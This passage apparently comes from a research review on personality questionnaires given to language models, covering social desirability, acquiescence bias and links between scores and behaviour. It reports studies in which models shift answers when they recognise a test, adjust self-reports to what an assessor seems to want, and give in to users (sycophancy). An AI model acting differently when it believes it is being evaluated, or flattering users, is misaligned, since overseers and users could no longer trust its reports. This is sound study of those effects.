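Salecha and colleagues think that models infer from the items that they are taking a personality test, and adjust their answers. To test whether models recognise the questionnaire, they showed them a few randomly chosen items and asked where the questions came from. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5.

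Recognition here means only that the model gives the right label when asked, which is unsurprising if the items were in its training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and finds strong contamination from the 44-item BFI. Its tests included whether a model had memorised the items and whether it could produce answers that hit a target score.

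The researchers also suggest that models which recognise the test more often show more bias. Their figures support this only loosely. GPT-4 and Llama 3 combine high recognition with large shifts. But GPT-3.5 recognised the test less often than PaLM 2 and shifted more, and Claude 3 recognised it more than 90 per cent of the time, yet its two versions shifted by only 0.29 and 0.62 standard deviations. Even a strong correlation across so few models would be hard to interpret, because newer and larger models differ from older ones in many other ways that could affect their answers.

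A better test is to change only whether the prompt identifies the questionnaire. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers then moved in the desirable direction even when the prompt contained a single item, by about as much as they did with five items and no such statement. Both conditions used the same model, so differences between models can't explain the result.

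GPT-4's scores still moved when it was given a single item, with no earlier answers to influence it. This helps rule out the explanation that earlier answers in a batch amplify a slight initial lean.

But recognition probably doesn't explain the whole shift. GPT-4 identified the survey over 90 per cent of the time from just five items, yet its average shift still grew from 0.71 points with batches of 10 to 0.82 with batches of 20. Perhaps it became surer of what the questions were, or consistency with its earlier answers played some part after all. A follow-up study could give the model twenty Big Five items labelled as something else, such as a proofreading exercise. If recognition causes the shift, a convincing false label should reduce it.

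### Could the models simply be agreeing more?

Acquiescence could be mistaken for a desire to please. If a model agreed more readily as the batch grew, its scores would rise on every scale with mostly forward-keyed items. Salecha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the questionnaire in two versions, one with every item forward-keyed and one with every item reverse-keyed using negations.

Suppose that a model's raw answers go from 3 to 4 purely because it agrees more. Its score would rise from 3 to 4 on a forward-keyed extraversion scale but fall from 3 to 2 on a reverse-keyed one. If acquiescence were the only cause of the shift, reversing every item would reverse the shift, and the model would look less extraverted, conscientious, open and agreeable in large batches than in small ones.

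With every item reverse-keyed, GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.37 points or 0.54 human standard deviations. This is less than half the original shift, so the wording clearly matters, but a greater tendency to agree with items can't produce a shift in that direction.

The all-forward version also suggests that acquiescence is not a large part of the effect. The standard questionnaire mixes forward- and reverse-keyed items, so extra agreement partly cancels out. When all the items are forward-keyed, extra agreement should push four of the five traits further in the desirable direction, making the shift larger. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations, slightly less than with the standard questionnaire.

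This leaves the halving under reversed items only partly explained. Salecha and colleagues point out that reverse-keyed items tend to form separate factors in human data and probably occupy a different region of a model's semantic space. A negated item, such as "I do not make friends easily", may also be less obviously good or bad, or just harder to answer consistently. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether human inventories apply to language models at all.

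### Does assistant training cause it?

Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, suspects that the effect comes from the last stage of training, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine what it learns to say. He told Stanford HAI that nobody taught the models to answer personality surveys this way. He thinks they picked up the behaviour from their training data, and that training on human feedback then reinforced it indirectly. Salecha thinks the effect is hard to attribute to any one phase, and suggests that the choice of training data matters too.

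In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Each model answered the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire three times under every combination of three system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation) and three temperatures, giving 27 answers per item.

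The researchers then used logistic regression on the scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a base or a tuned model.

| Trait | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | < .001 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | .041 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | .739 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | .089 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | .003 |

A positive coefficient means that a model with a higher score is more likely to be instruction-tuned. If the other scores stay the same, a rise of one standard deviation in openness multiplies the odds by e^1.48, or about 4.4, and the same rise in neuroticism multiplies them by e^−1.20, or about 0.3. Han and colleagues also say that tuned models sit about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, but a logistic coefficient doesn't measure the distance between groups. The coefficients are better evidence for the direction of the differences than for their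 size.

Openness, agreeableness and neuroticism differ as social desirability would predict, while extraversion and conscientiousness show no significant change. This fits poorly with the idea that assistant training teaches models to present themselves well in general, because conscientiousness is as admirable as the other traits and moved the most in GPT-4's batches. The result would fit better with training that rewards particular qualities. Developers want an assistant to be curious, kind and calm, and may have less reason to make it sound outgoing. But each coefficient holds the other scores constant, so a trait that rises together with the others could appear unchanged.

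The base models' answers varied significantly more than the tuned models' on every Big Five trait except agreeableness. Random answers pull every score towards 3, so some of the difference in scores may arise because the tuned models respond to the items and the base models often don't. The comparison therefore can't show whether tuning creates the profile or brings out one that was already present in the text the model learned from.

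Han and colleagues also compared the level of the scores, not the shift between small and large batches. Someone would have to run Salecha's batches on a base model and its tuned version to find out whether assistant training causes the shift.

### Telling a model to fake

Psychologists have long studied faking by asking people either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression, then comparing the answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran this experiment on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had every model answer as each persona under both instructions. The answers therefore describe the personas, not the models' default profiles.

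For each trait they calculated an effect size:

d = mean shift across personas / standard deviation of the shifts

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a more desirable profile. If faking raises the personas' scores by 0.6 on average and the standard deviation of those increases is 0.3, then d is 2. These values can't be compared with the 1.20 that Salecha and colleagues found, because the denominator here is the spread of the increases rather than the spread of scores among people.

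When models were told to fake on an ordinary rating scale, their scores showed a significant shift in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. Okada and colleagues describe the effects as similar in size to those in studies of people told to fake.

The models are also good at judging which traits people admire. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 trait adjectives for desirability, and each model's ratings correlated at .95 with average human ratings. They used the same two models to rate the questionnaire items, then assembled 30 pairs of statements that were almost equally desirable but belonged to different traits. One pair is "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", and another is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The model has to indicate which statement describes the persona better, and by how much, so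 it can't fully endorse every desirable statement.

With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the personas' intended profiles somewhat less closely than ratings did, though most correlations stayed at .50 or above. This may be partly because the pairs provide 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings. The models received the same instruction in both formats, so the large drop in faking is good evidence that the original shifts came from the desirability of the statements.

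This kind of experiment shows what models can do on request. A model that follows instructions well should be able to fake its answers, just as it should be able to play any other role, so its success is weak evidence of how it answers when nobody has asked it to make a good impression.

### Hints instead of instructions

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) described a setting to the models without saying how to answer. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, using about 1,000 multiple-choice items per trait about everyday situations. In the baseline condition, they told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In other conditions, they told it that it was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, or being evaluated for a court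 that was considering its return to society.

Most models gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic answers in these settings than at baseline, particularly in the job application. Psychopathy changed less consistently, partly because several models already scored near zero.

Popa and colleagues also described settings in which unpleasant traits might be an advantage, such as a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees. Most models then scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism, though the pattern was less consistent. When the prompt openly asked for a ruthless profile, most models' scores on these two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points. Under some of the explicit instructions, between 37 and 61 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered, probably because of safety mechanisms.

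These results suggest that models adapt to what an assessor seems to want, which isn't always what society admires. A treatment centre wants kind staff, while a company planning layoffs may want a hard manager, and the models' answers shifted to match. A more innocent explanation is that the model takes the setting as a description of a character and answers as that applicant would. The design can't distinguish between these explanations. The traits tested were also not the Big Five, though Machiavellianism is close to the opposite of agreeableness.

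A smaller comparison in *GenPT* (2026) does use the Big Five. One prompt sets the questionnaire in a job interview and invites the model to show its best self. Another sets it in a confidential counselling room and asks for honesty; in studies, people tend to report more distress in that setting. Most of the model's answers matched those under a neutral prompt. Those that changed leaned in the same direction under both prompts, with an index of 0.60 for the interview and 0.61 for counselling, where 0.5 means no lean. Promising confidentiality and asking for honesty therefore don't seem to make a model's self-report less flattering.

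### Newer models

The newest models in Salecha's study date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the batch experiment on the leading models of 2026. The work on faking shows that more recent models can still produce a desirable profile and will do so when given a hint, but it doesn't show how far their answers shift merely because they see more items. We also can't safely assume that the earlier trend towards larger shifts in larger models continues, because Okada and colleagues found no uniform relation between a model's size and its faking.

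Fedorinina and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how current models answer when they aren't told to impress. They gave 22 models the Eysenck inventory, which includes a Lie Scale. Its questions cover small faults that nearly everyone has, such as gossiping or being late, and the score is the number of implausibly virtuous answers. Eighteen models had elevated scores, and the exceptions were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models.

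The same models mostly scored high on neuroticism, which a person trying to look good would avoid. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, many replied that they had no experience and had portrayed a hypothetical, well-balanced person. One explanation from o4-mini was that it had no real self and was not allowed to lie, so it had answered 1 throughout. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its answers. Still, the explanations point to a difficulty with using a Lie Scale on a chatbot, because a claim never to have been late for work, which is probably a lie when a person makes it, may be true of a chatbot.

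## Do the scores describe the model or the wording of the items?

Models often agree with contradictory statements, for example that they are talkative and that they are quiet. Their extraversion scores then depend on how many items raise the score when the model agrees and how many lower it, so a ranking of models by extraversion may really be a ranking by how readily they agree.

### Agreeing with opposites

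Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found this in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B. They gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. For each respondent, they scored the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, after the usual reverse scoring, and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference is near 0 for consistent answers, as it was on average for the humans, and 4 for a respondent who answers 5 to every item.

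GPT-4's difference was 0.6, larger than that of 89 per cent of the people but not statistically significant. The differences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached 1.5, which is rare among people (p < .005).

Sühr and colleagues then had the models answer the BFI-2 as 100 different personas, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. In people, the items for each trait form their own group, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. No model reproduced the five groups. GPT-4 partly separated the two kinds of item, and the other models did not. A researcher who checked only Cronbach's alpha would have missed these problems, because it averaged at least .90 for GPT-4 and at least .85 for Llama 2.

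Even human answers did poorly on this test. When each trait had a single factor, they scored .79 on a fit index where .95 is the usual minimum, and GPT-4's answers scored slightly lower, at .74 to .78. The personas were also short lists of facts, such as being a vegan or having a marketing job, which give a model little basis for varying the five traits separately.

### Separating trait from bias

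In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff extended the comparison to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open and 10 proprietary) and 29 instruments. Five of the instruments are the Big Five scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measure risk-taking with questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and 1,507 people had completed them. Each model counted as one respondent and was given no persona. Every item was presented in a new conversation at temperature zero.

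Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with a simple equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The value of k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. The response bias, b, moves both in the same direction. It is positive for a respondent who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree. The term ε is random error on the individual item.

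Over many items the errors roughly cancel, which leaves two averages of the raw answers:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. Rearranging gives an estimate of each:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

A model's answers might average 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is then 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2, or 3.3, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3, or 0.9. The model is close to neutral on extraversion, but its answers lean strongly towards agreement. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would score it at 4.2 and make it look outgoing, while one with only reverse-keyed items would score it at 6 − 3.6, or 2.4, and make it look withdrawn.

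If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias b cancels only when p is one half. The difference that Sühr and colleagues calculated equals 2b, so b was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and about 0.75 for the other two models.

### What people differ in, and what models differ in

The correlation between the forward and reverse means shows how the members of a group differ. If they differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree more with "Worry about things" agree less with "Remain calm under pressure", so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in readiness to agree, both means are high for some people and low for others, so the correlation is positive.

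On neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. The other four traits gave the same contrast.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

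The last column leaves out five models that each gave the same answer to all 300 items. Excluding them weakens the correlations, but all of them stay positive.

The correlation also gives the share of the differences that comes from bias. Write σ²θ for the variance of the trait and σ²b for the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are independent. The covariance of the two means is then σ²b − σ²θ, because the bias pulls them together and the trait pulls them apart. Each mean has a variance of σ²b + σ²θ, if there are enough items to ignore random error. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

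ρ = (σ²b − σ²θ) / (σ²b + σ²θ)

and solving for the bias share gives:

σ²b / (σ²b + σ²θ) = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 − .82)/2, or 9 per cent, of the differences between people and (1 + .68)/2, or 84 per cent, of the differences between models. Across the five traits, its share ranges from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

These percentages describe differences between respondents, not the make-up of any one score. If all 56 models were equally calm, the trait variance would be zero, and even tiny differences in bias would account for 100 per cent of the differences between their scores. That explanation is unlikely here, because the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits and their biases vary widely. Models that ignored what the items say would produce this pattern, since answering 4 to everything gives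 a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1. GPT-4's near-neutral scores when Salecha and colleagues gave it one item at a time also fit this pattern.

The confidence intervals treat the 56 models as independent respondents, but many belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. It would have to be much larger for the two groups' intervals to overlap.

### Larger and newer models

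Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, model size made little difference to the bias. The correlation between the magnitude of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25 and was not significant for any trait.

Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026, including three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4 and one each of Gemini and Grok. These models showed significantly less bias than the open models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was roughly double the median person's on openness and extraversion.

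Across the instruments with both forward and reverse items, including those for risk, the average size of the bias was 0.23 in proprietary models and 0.48 in open ones. It was 0.09 for the average person, but this understates the bias of individuals, whose leanings towards agreeing and disagreeing cancel out in an average. The forward and reverse means still correlated positively among the proprietary models, though less strongly than among the open ones, and ten models are too few for a firm estimate. The case against comparing default models is therefore strongest for open models of modest size and more tentative for the leading commercial ones.

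Bias was also larger on the risk instruments, averaging 0.51, compared with 0.30 on the Big Five. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data probably contain more about personality tests than about risk tests. If so, the good results on the IPIP-NEO may come partly from familiarity with the questionnaire.

### Why unbalanced scales look reliable

Soto and John warn that acquiescence inflates the consistency of unbalanced scales, and this applies to models too. If every item is forward-keyed, models that tend to agree score high on all of them and models that tend to disagree score low, so the items correlate even if the answers have nothing to do with the trait. On a balanced scale, reverse scoring flips the scores on half the items, and the correlations roughly cancel.

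Tasks have the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear to prefer risk.

Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between a scale's items, so an instrument's balance was almost enough to predict how consistent the models would look on it. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which most researchers would call good to excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52.

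The link was much weaker, at −.41, for people who took the same instruments. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on unbalanced scales and more consistent on balanced ones. Reverse-keyed items may still make people's answers somewhat less consistent, perhaps because these items measure the trait slightly less well.

To try to remove the pattern, Meyer and colleagues showed the model its earlier items or hid them, read either its written answer or its probabilities, and reversed the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. Negation is common in reverse-keyed items, and language models handle it unreliably, but leaving negated items out of the IPIP-NEO changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by .08 at most.

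Reversing the answer scale on half the items might separate the trait from the bias without writing new items, but this hasn't been tested. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't help.

### Why wanting to look good counts as trait

In this equation, social desirability shows up in the trait score, not as response bias. Averages of 4.6 on forward-keyed friendliness items and 1.4 on reverse-keyed ones give a trait score of 4.6 and a bias of 0, whether the respondent is friendly or gives these answers only because they are socially desirable.

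The trait term therefore covers anything that makes answers follow the content of the items in the keyed direction, whether a lasting disposition, self-flattery, or knowledge of how the test works. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found in GPT-4 would register as a change in θ. Their result and the bias shares concern separate distortions, and a model can have both. Self-flattery adds to the trait variance only if its strength differs between models. If it is equal, it only raises the average score. Any such differences are counted in the 10 to 19 per cent left over for traits, so that figure, if anything, overstates the role of lasting dispositions.

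Acquiescence doesn't fully describe the models' bias either, because some models tend to disagree with items. Training that rewards agreement with users should have pushed them all towards agreeing. Each model's tendency is fairly stable across similar instruments, so random noise doesn't explain it. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

Rewording the items gives some idea of what the trait term contains. In one experiment, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* rewrote all 84 items of the BFI and a values questionnaire to make their purpose less obvious, while keeping the meaning and the keying. For instance, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". A program that matched BFI items to traits by their wording was right for 77 per cent of the original items and 48 per cent of the new versions.

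With the original items, instruction-tuned models had more sharply separated profiles than their base versions, and the measure of separation, a share of variance explained, rose from .417 to .613 on average. With the disguised items, tuning made less difference in all four pairs of models. This is at best weak evidence that models respond partly to the trait they recognise in an item, and not only to the behaviour it describes. The p-value was .0625, the lowest that a one-sided sign test can give with four pairs.

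### How much do models differ at all?

Zierahn and colleagues tested a much larger group of models. They first checked five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning whether the items suitably describe the trait being measured. The original human items failed, but items adapted for language models could pass. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

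Although the questionnaire's items suit a chatbot, differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least .92, whereas scores for different traits correlated at .19 on average among the Berkeley students.

The traits could merge for a mundane reason. Models that follow the content of the items and describe themselves as good assistants will score well on several traits at once, while models that answer more or less at random will score near the midpoint on all of them. This difference would look like one broad dimension running from random answers to flattering ones. Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on desirable traits than their base versions, which is consistent with this explanation.

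The 3 per cent and the 81 to 90 per cent aren't directly comparable, because Zierahn and colleagues measured how large the differences between models are relative to all the variation in scores, while Meyer and colleagues measured what those differences consist of. They can both be right if the differences between models are small and mostly due to bias.

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from earlier the same year, compares the published evidence with six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait. A trait should come from something internal, last over time, hold across situations, distinguish individuals, predict behaviour, and aptly describe the person. The paper concludes that models don't fully meet any of these criteria. Some of the verdicts rest on thin evidence. For example, the paper calls the existing studies of stability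 over time inconclusive, so models may be stable even though nobody has shown it.

### Profiles that identify a model

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Sha, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes. Each model completed the set five times in Chinese and five times in English. The models differed significantly on 19 of the 20 dimensions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had clearly different ones.

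The researchers also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to recognise a model by its answers. After training on four of the five runs, the classifiers named the right model in the remaining run 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Classifiers trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones were right up to 78 per cent of the time, and up to 73 per cent in the other direction. A model's answers are clearly not just noise, and some of the patterns that identify it are present in both languages.

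What identifies a model needn't be its personality. Sha and colleagues don't separate trait from response bias, and a stable bias would identify a model just as well. Two models with the same extraversion of 3.3 but biases of 0.2 and 0.9 would give visibly different answers on every run, in both languages. In Sha and colleagues' data, 13 per cent of the items still had no valid answer after up to five attempts per item, and the pattern of missing answers identified the model 67 to 78 per cent of the time without any trait scores. A classifier can also tell models apart by small differences if they are consistent, so these results are compatible with the 3 per cent found by Zierahn and colleagues.

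*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) does separate bias from other sources of variation, but for words instead of questionnaire items. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or concrete each word is, producing about 75 million ratings. The study splits the variation in these ratings into the models' shared rating of each word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its differences from the shared rating on particular words, and noise.

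The models' particular views accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations, with 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance explained.

So models have individual tendencies that a general lean towards high or low ratings can't explain. Some of these tendencies may still come from how a model uses the scale. A model that favours extreme numbers will rate some words too high and others too low, and the analysis has no separate term for that. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether these tendencies predict anything a model does, and word ratings are very different from measures of the Big Five.

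### Would a questionnaire written for models do better?

Human questionnaires may cover the wrong topics for language models. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses.

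Factor analysis of 25 models' answers to the direct items gave five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in the second half of the data, and each had an alpha of at least .93. None correlated significantly with the BFI after correction for multiple comparisons.

The high alphas do not necessarily contradict the finding that models become inconsistent on balanced scales. Contreras kept only the 100 items that grouped together best, and chose each item's scoring direction from how it behaved in the data, not from its intended keying. If a habit of agreeing had moved a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item in the same direction, this procedure would have counted them as consistent.

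The scenarios provide a better check, and the questionnaire did badly on it. The 25 models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios aimed at the same habits, with an average correlation of −.07. The results still depended on how Contreras asked the questions, even though the subject now suited the models.

### Can the favourable validation still be right?

Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300-item IPIP-NEO and found high reliability and close agreement between questionnaires in the better instruction-tuned models. They varied personas within one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues later compared default models with one another, so the studies' differing results don't directly contradict each other.

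In the equation, a constant bias has no effect on the correlation between the forward and reverse means. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.5 whatever persona it plays. A shy persona with a trait level of 1.8 then has a forward mean of 2.3 and a reverse mean of 4.7. An outgoing persona with a trait level of 4.2 has a forward mean of 4.7 and a reverse mean of 2.3. One mean rises as the other falls, as in people.

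Two default models could both have a trait level of 3.3 but have biases of −0.2 and 0.9. Their forward means would be 3.1 and 4.2, and their reverse means 2.5 and 3.6. Both means are 1.1 higher for the second model, entirely because of its bias. The same questionnaire can therefore work for ranking the personas that one model plays but fail for ranking different models.

The experiment in which Serapio-García and colleagues set each trait at nine levels supports this explanation. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each IPIP-NEO trait are reverse-keyed, so switching from answering 1 on every item to answering 5 on every item would move a score by at most 0.8 points. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by 3.67 points on average, so the model must have responded to the content of the items. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores moved by only 0.78 points, which bias could in principle produce.

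The reliability figures are weaker evidence. Serapio-García and colleagues counted an alpha of .90 or more as excellent. With 60 items per trait, alpha reaches .90 when the items correlate at only .13 on average, so answers can contain a good deal of bias and still reach it. Bias alone couldn't produce a value that high, because on a scale with 40 per cent reverse-keyed items it would give an alpha of at most about .59. With a nearly even split between regular and reverse-keyed items, alpha would be negative, which may explain some of the negative alphas in the base model PaLM 62B.

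Some of the disagreement remains, because Sühr and colleagues also varied personas within a model and still found no five-trait structure. One model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, was tested in both studies. Its scores for the same trait on two questionnaires correlated at .82 in the favourable study, yet its answers to individual items didn't form five groups in Sühr and colleagues' study. Both results are possible because a score averages many items and hides how each one behaves. The favourable study also found that the model's scores for different traits correlated at about .43, so in both studies its traits were less distinct than people's.

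A half-point difference in extraversion between two chatbots means little unless it appears in both the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed items when each set is scored separately. When a capable model simulates people, the IPIP-NEO can distinguish a strongly shy persona from a strongly outgoing one. How well it distinguishes ordinary personas, which differ less, depends on whether the model's bias stays constant across personas. Meyer and colleagues tested only default models, but their comparison of forward and reverse means would work equally well on personas.

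## Do the scores predict what a model does?

A developer might use a questionnaire to find out quickly whether a model will give in to users who are wrong, make reckless decisions or overstate its confidence. This works only if the scores are related to how the model behaves. Researchers have tested this by giving the same models both questionnaires and tasks, and have mostly found a weak relation or none.

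### Four tasks borrowed from psychology

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire and, in separate conversations, did four tasks.

In the risk-taking task, the prompt describes a game with 32 face-down cards, some of which win points while the others lose them. The first losing card ends the game. The model chooses how many cards to turn over, and a higher number counts as taking more risk. But the prompt also tells the model to maximise its points, so its choice may reflect a calculation of the best number rather than its attitude to risk.

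*Social bias.* The model receives words such as "peace", "violence", "joy" and "hostile", and must assign each to one of two groups, such as Black or White. The task is based on the Implicit Association Test, which times people's reactions to detect associations they might not admit to. The text version has no timing, so it records only which group the model picks for each word.

In the honesty test, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees the question and its answer again and gives a second rating. This produces two scores, one for how far confidence exceeds accuracy and one for how much the two ratings differ. Half the questions include made-up entities, which a well-calibrated model should be unsure about.

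In the sycophancy test, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer. It then gets the same dilemma again, with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score is how often the model changes its answer.

Han and colleagues used the same 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repeat as in their comparison of base and tuned models. They used regression to see whether higher trait scores went with higher or lower task scores, and checked whether the direction matched research on people. For example, more conscientious people tend to take fewer risks, and more agreeable people tend to conform more.

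About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant, so at least some scores were probably related to behaviour. Of the significant links, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A link in the opposite direction could still be useful if it were the same in every model. But higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models and with less among the six small ones. Both results were significant, so a developer couldn't apply a rule learned from one group to the other.

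The largest models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64 per cent were in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3 235B result was clearly above chance.

### An agreeable persona that gives in no more often

Han and colleagues also tried to change behaviour directly by giving the models a persona made of trait words. They then used regression to test whether the questionnaire scores or the task results could predict whether a model had been given a persona.

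A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had been given an agreeable persona by about 52 (coefficient 3.95, p < .001). For sycophancy, the multiplier was only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = .67), so how often a model gave in to the user was almost no help in guessing whether it had been told to be agreeable.

The result depended somewhat on how the persona was worded. Across three wordings, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest value was significant. A persona with strong self-regulation raised the model's self-reported self-regulation under all three wordings but had no significant effect on the number of cards the model turned over.

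Personas do affect some of what a model writes, such as the social media posts in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. A post has room for cheerful or gloomy words, whereas the sycophancy task allows only a one-word answer and tells the model to choose the more ethical one. Even an agreeable character could reasonably keep its view of a moral dilemma. The persona result is therefore good evidence that self-reports can change without a particular behaviour changing, but weaker evidence that personas have no effect on behaviour in general.

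Changing a model's internal features may have more effect. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, strengthened and weakened trait-related features in one 8-billion-parameter model. This changed the advice the model chose in everyday situations and its performance on tests of social skill. The experiment shows that these features can influence behaviour, but not that a questionnaire measures them.

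### Were these the wrong questions?

Several members of the same team later argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) that the first test had been too hard. They point out that broad traits predict single acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Whether someone turns over a tenth card, for example, depends on much besides personality. The earlier study had also put questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations, so the model had no access to its answers when it did the tasks.

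They therefore turned to the Theory of Planned Behavior, which psychologists use to predict specific actions. According to the theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. The intention then predicts the act. Its questions specify the behaviour and the circumstances. A Big Five item might ask whether someone is cautious, while a question based on the theory asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

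Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and had them do versions of the same four tasks. For each task they wrote two policies. In the sycophancy task, for example, one policy was to rely on independent judgement and the other was to defer when uncertain. The model rated its attitude, intention and so on towards one policy, then did the task, and the researchers scored how well its behaviour fitted that policy. They ran each model with both policies under 27 combinations of settings, which gave about 54 observations per model and task.

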